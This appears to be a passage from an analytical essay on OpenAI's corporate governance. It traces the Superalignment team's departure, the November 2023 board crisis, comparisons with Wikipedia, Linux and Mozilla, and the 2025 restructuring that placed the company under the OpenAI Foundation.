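The safety dispute became much easier to see in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team as a separate unit. *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* reported that at least some of the team's staff and computing power would go to other units, presumably ones focused on products. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI created a mission alignment team later that year to promote the company's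 stated purpose, but later disbanded it too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Leike's complaint supports the first two premises more strongly than anything the Chinese commentators had in November 2023, because it came from a named manager who had been in charge of the work. But he was not on the board, and his account of a struggle over resources does not explain why the directors acted that November.

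Goldman (2024) argues in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the turmoil of May 2024 revived the trouble of the previous November. Altman's candour was also in question again. Former employees revealed that OpenAI had tied their shares to agreements not to criticise the company. Altman wrote that he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it (Fortune, 2024).

Silicon Valley 101 released E153 on 4 June, a week after Toner's interview. The guest was 骆轶航 (Luo Yihang), founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology publication 硅星人, according to the show's guest page. The episode description opens with the end of the Superalignment team and OpenAI's removal of a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, followed by questions about what to make of the upheaval and the 大雷 (big landmines) that might still lie ahead.

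The title no longer mentions two forces and focuses on Altman and the company. The episode's tags include Altman's name, "investment" and "economy", but not Sutskever's name, although Sutskever had left the company only three weeks earlier.

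## A nonprofit board in charge of a company

The title of Silicon Valley 101's video of 23 November 2023 calls OpenAI's structure 奇葩 (qipa), a word that once meant a rare flower and is now everyday slang for something weird. The title mentions the structure before the board conflict, which suggests that the makers used the structure to explain the conflict, but there is no known record of their argument. OpenAI published the main rules of its structure in 2019.

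### How the structure worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later, its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. According to OpenAI (2019), they thought no existing legal form would let them raise that much and still put the mission first. They therefore created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no power to choose the directors.

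The cap limited how much each investor could take out, but not how large the company could grow or how hard it could compete. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, the company could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, and a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the cap would double in about four years.

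The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake, and OpenAI put this warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

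Microsoft accepted these terms. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion in January 2023 (国际金融报, 2023). Its total commitment came to about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. In *No one person should be trusted here*, Marcus quotes an analysis by the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, who explained that one aim of the structure was to stop any single technology giant from controlling AGI. A Microsoft director would probably also have had to abstain from the votes that mattered most to Microsoft.

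Microsoft got much of what it wanted by contract instead. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and used them in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in 2023. But the licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's directors decided when OpenAI had reached it. On paper, a board on which Microsoft had no vote could deny it the most valuable technology.

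### Why a lawful dismissal did not last

When the directors dismissed Altman, they had legal control of OpenAI, and no investor or employee could outvote them. Their practical control was weaker, because the company needed researchers, computers and a steady supply of money, and the nonprofit could not provide any of these by itself.

More than 700 employees signed the letter. ViniWang put that at 95% of the staff, which implies a staff of roughly 750. Their threat to resign would have been less believable if each had needed to find a new job. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, so they could leave together and keep working for him at a company that already had computers and a licence to OpenAI's models.

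The offer also weakened the directors' case for holding out. If the staff left, the nonprofit would still control OpenAI, but much of the research would continue at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put humanity ahead of shareholders. Even a director who cared only about the mission might have seen that as worse than giving in.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, but a pending share sale gave them a reason to want Altman back rather than follow him there. The sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and employees could lose their proceeds if they moved to Microsoft or stayed at a company that investors no longer trusted. Altman's return was the most likely way to save the sale.

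Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, pointed to these incentives in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She said the employees who wanted Altman back "all have an interest in the for-profit". The nonprofit's original staff had moved to the company, which left few people besides the directors to speak for the nonprofit. Money may not have been the employees' only motive, since they had also received almost no explanation for Altman's dismissal.

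Delay also favored the staff. Asplund writes in *OpenAI governance by force* that OpenAI had raised roughly $13.3 billion by the time it reached $1 billion in revenue in 2023, and it was still unprofitable. Uber had raised about $1.5 billion before it reached the same revenue, and WeWork about $6 billion. A company that used capital so quickly could hardly spend months rebuilding its staff while its former employees worked for its main investor.

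### Whether the structure failed or the directors used it badly

Kahn blamed the structure, which he said was "basically a time bomb" from the moment Altman made the first deal with Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI had adopted the structure to keep control away from a technology giant, and then relied on one for most of its money. The directors could still act against the investors' wishes, but with each new investment OpenAI had more to lose if they did.

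The case against the directors rests on how they acted. They rushed the decision, as WilmerHale and Sutskever both later said, and they didn't prepare Microsoft for it. According to 国际金融报, Satya Nadella said on the day of the dismissal that he had known nothing about it. The board depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it might at least have planned for Microsoft's reaction.

If the directors had presented their evidence and had a successor ready whom the staff trusted, fewer employees might have signed, and Microsoft might have waited before making an offer. But the share sale and the need for capital would have been the same. Poor handling explains why the board's position collapsed in five days better than it explains why almost everyone with money or a job at stake wanted the same outcome. The structure had done nothing to prevent that alignment of interests.

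The directors' legal power gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Nobody could simply remove them, so Altman's supporters needed their agreement to a new board. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat and still had it in late 2026.

### E134 and the Wikipedia model

Silicon Valley 101 discussed who should choose such directors in E134, an episode of just over an hour released in December 2023. The episode is tagged with the names 周载南 (Zhou Zainan) and 张璐 (Zhang Lu), and Zhou's name also appears on an episode about cryptocurrency regulation from six weeks earlier. E134's description recommends Wikipedia's elections and says that Wikipedia, the Linux Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation have all confronted Microsoft directly, and that open source is growing in unexpected ways.

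The description does not detail the three "classic battles" of the title. They are probably Wikipedia's displacement of Microsoft's encyclopedia, Encarta, the competition between the operating systems Linux and Windows on servers, and the competition between Mozilla's Firefox browser and Internet Explorer. These examples would be encouraging to people who had just seen a nonprofit board give way to an alliance of staff and investors.

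OpenAI's directors had a duty to humanity, but no group of people had elected them or had much reason to defend them. Wikipedia's way of choosing directors addresses this weakness. Volunteer editors vote on candidates for some of the board seats at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, so some of its directors have supporters who chose them.

It is hard to say who could have voted at OpenAI, though. An election among the staff would have given the choice to people with shares in the company, nearly all of whom wanted the board to resign. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, are unpaid and own no part of Wikipedia. A public vote would have needed rules on who could take part, and a few organised groups might have dominated it.

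The need for capital is an even larger difference. The Wikimedia Foundation recently took in about $209 million in a year, and at that rate it would need more than sixty years to collect what OpenAI had raised by 2023. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and other companies pay many of the programmers who work on Linux. OpenAI had to buy its computing power and pay its researchers, and it gave investors and employees a share of the profits in return.

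Mozilla is the closest of the three to OpenAI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described OpenAI's original design as "a Mozilla-like structure", according to a transcript Tang published. Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation controls a company, which makes Firefox and earns most of its money from search engines, chiefly Google. But the foundation owns the whole company, so Mozilla's employees could not have faced a choice between their board and a sale of their own shares.

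Contributors who reject an open-source project's leadership can also leave and start again without a rich sponsor, because anyone can copy Wikipedia's text or the code of Linux and Firefox and continue the work elsewhere. But OpenAI kept its most advanced models private. Its staff could leave as individuals, but only Microsoft had both a licence to those models and the means to employ everyone. Unlike the three nonprofits in E134, which competed with Microsoft from outside, OpenAI's board confronted a company that already financed OpenAI's work.

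### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's new board soon wanted a different structure. In a post on 27 December 2024, it described the goal as "a stronger non-profit supported by the for-profit's success" (OpenAI, 2024). This first plan would have had the business run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health and education.

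Chan Loui objected that grant money could not make up for the nonprofit losing its position inside the company. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said the nonprofit could make sure the work was safe only from that position. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also intervened. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in the state, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed its restructuring on 28 October.

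The campaign group behind Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the old structure and the first plan:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What control does the nonprofit have? | Management of the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, can remove them and approves safety decisions |
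| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial claim? | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity and a warrant |

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Profit caps no longer apply. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would give the Foundation's directors a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution.

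The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its consent to change the mission or sell the business. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk limits would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

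However, shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which they could not do in 2023. If all ordinary shares carry equal votes, Microsoft and the other holders could reach two-thirds without the Foundation, but about nine-tenths of their shares would have to vote together. This would be easier if the Foundation sold its stake.

A dismissal like Altman's would also work differently today. Either the company's board would have to dismiss him, or the Foundation would have to replace that board first. Unless the directors treated the matter as a safety issue, they would have to weigh shareholders' interests, which the directors in 2023 did not have to do. A dispute about a chief executive's honesty might or might not count as a safety issue.

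### The Foundation in late 2026

The two boards still share most of their members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

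The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal closed, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The directors tried to do so in November 2023, but their defeat strengthens his objection. The new safety powers are more specific than anything the old board published, and the attorneys general can enforce them. Their use still depends on directors being willing to act against a company that most of them also help run.

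The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with shares and rights worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year. By December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion in eight months, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI, so a decision to halt an important model could reduce the value of its assets.

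OpenAI now depends somewhat less on Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing power, but OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An independent panel must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, which was up to the nonprofit's directors in 2023. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. New shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and its share of any vote to remove directors, but it would keep its right to appoint them.
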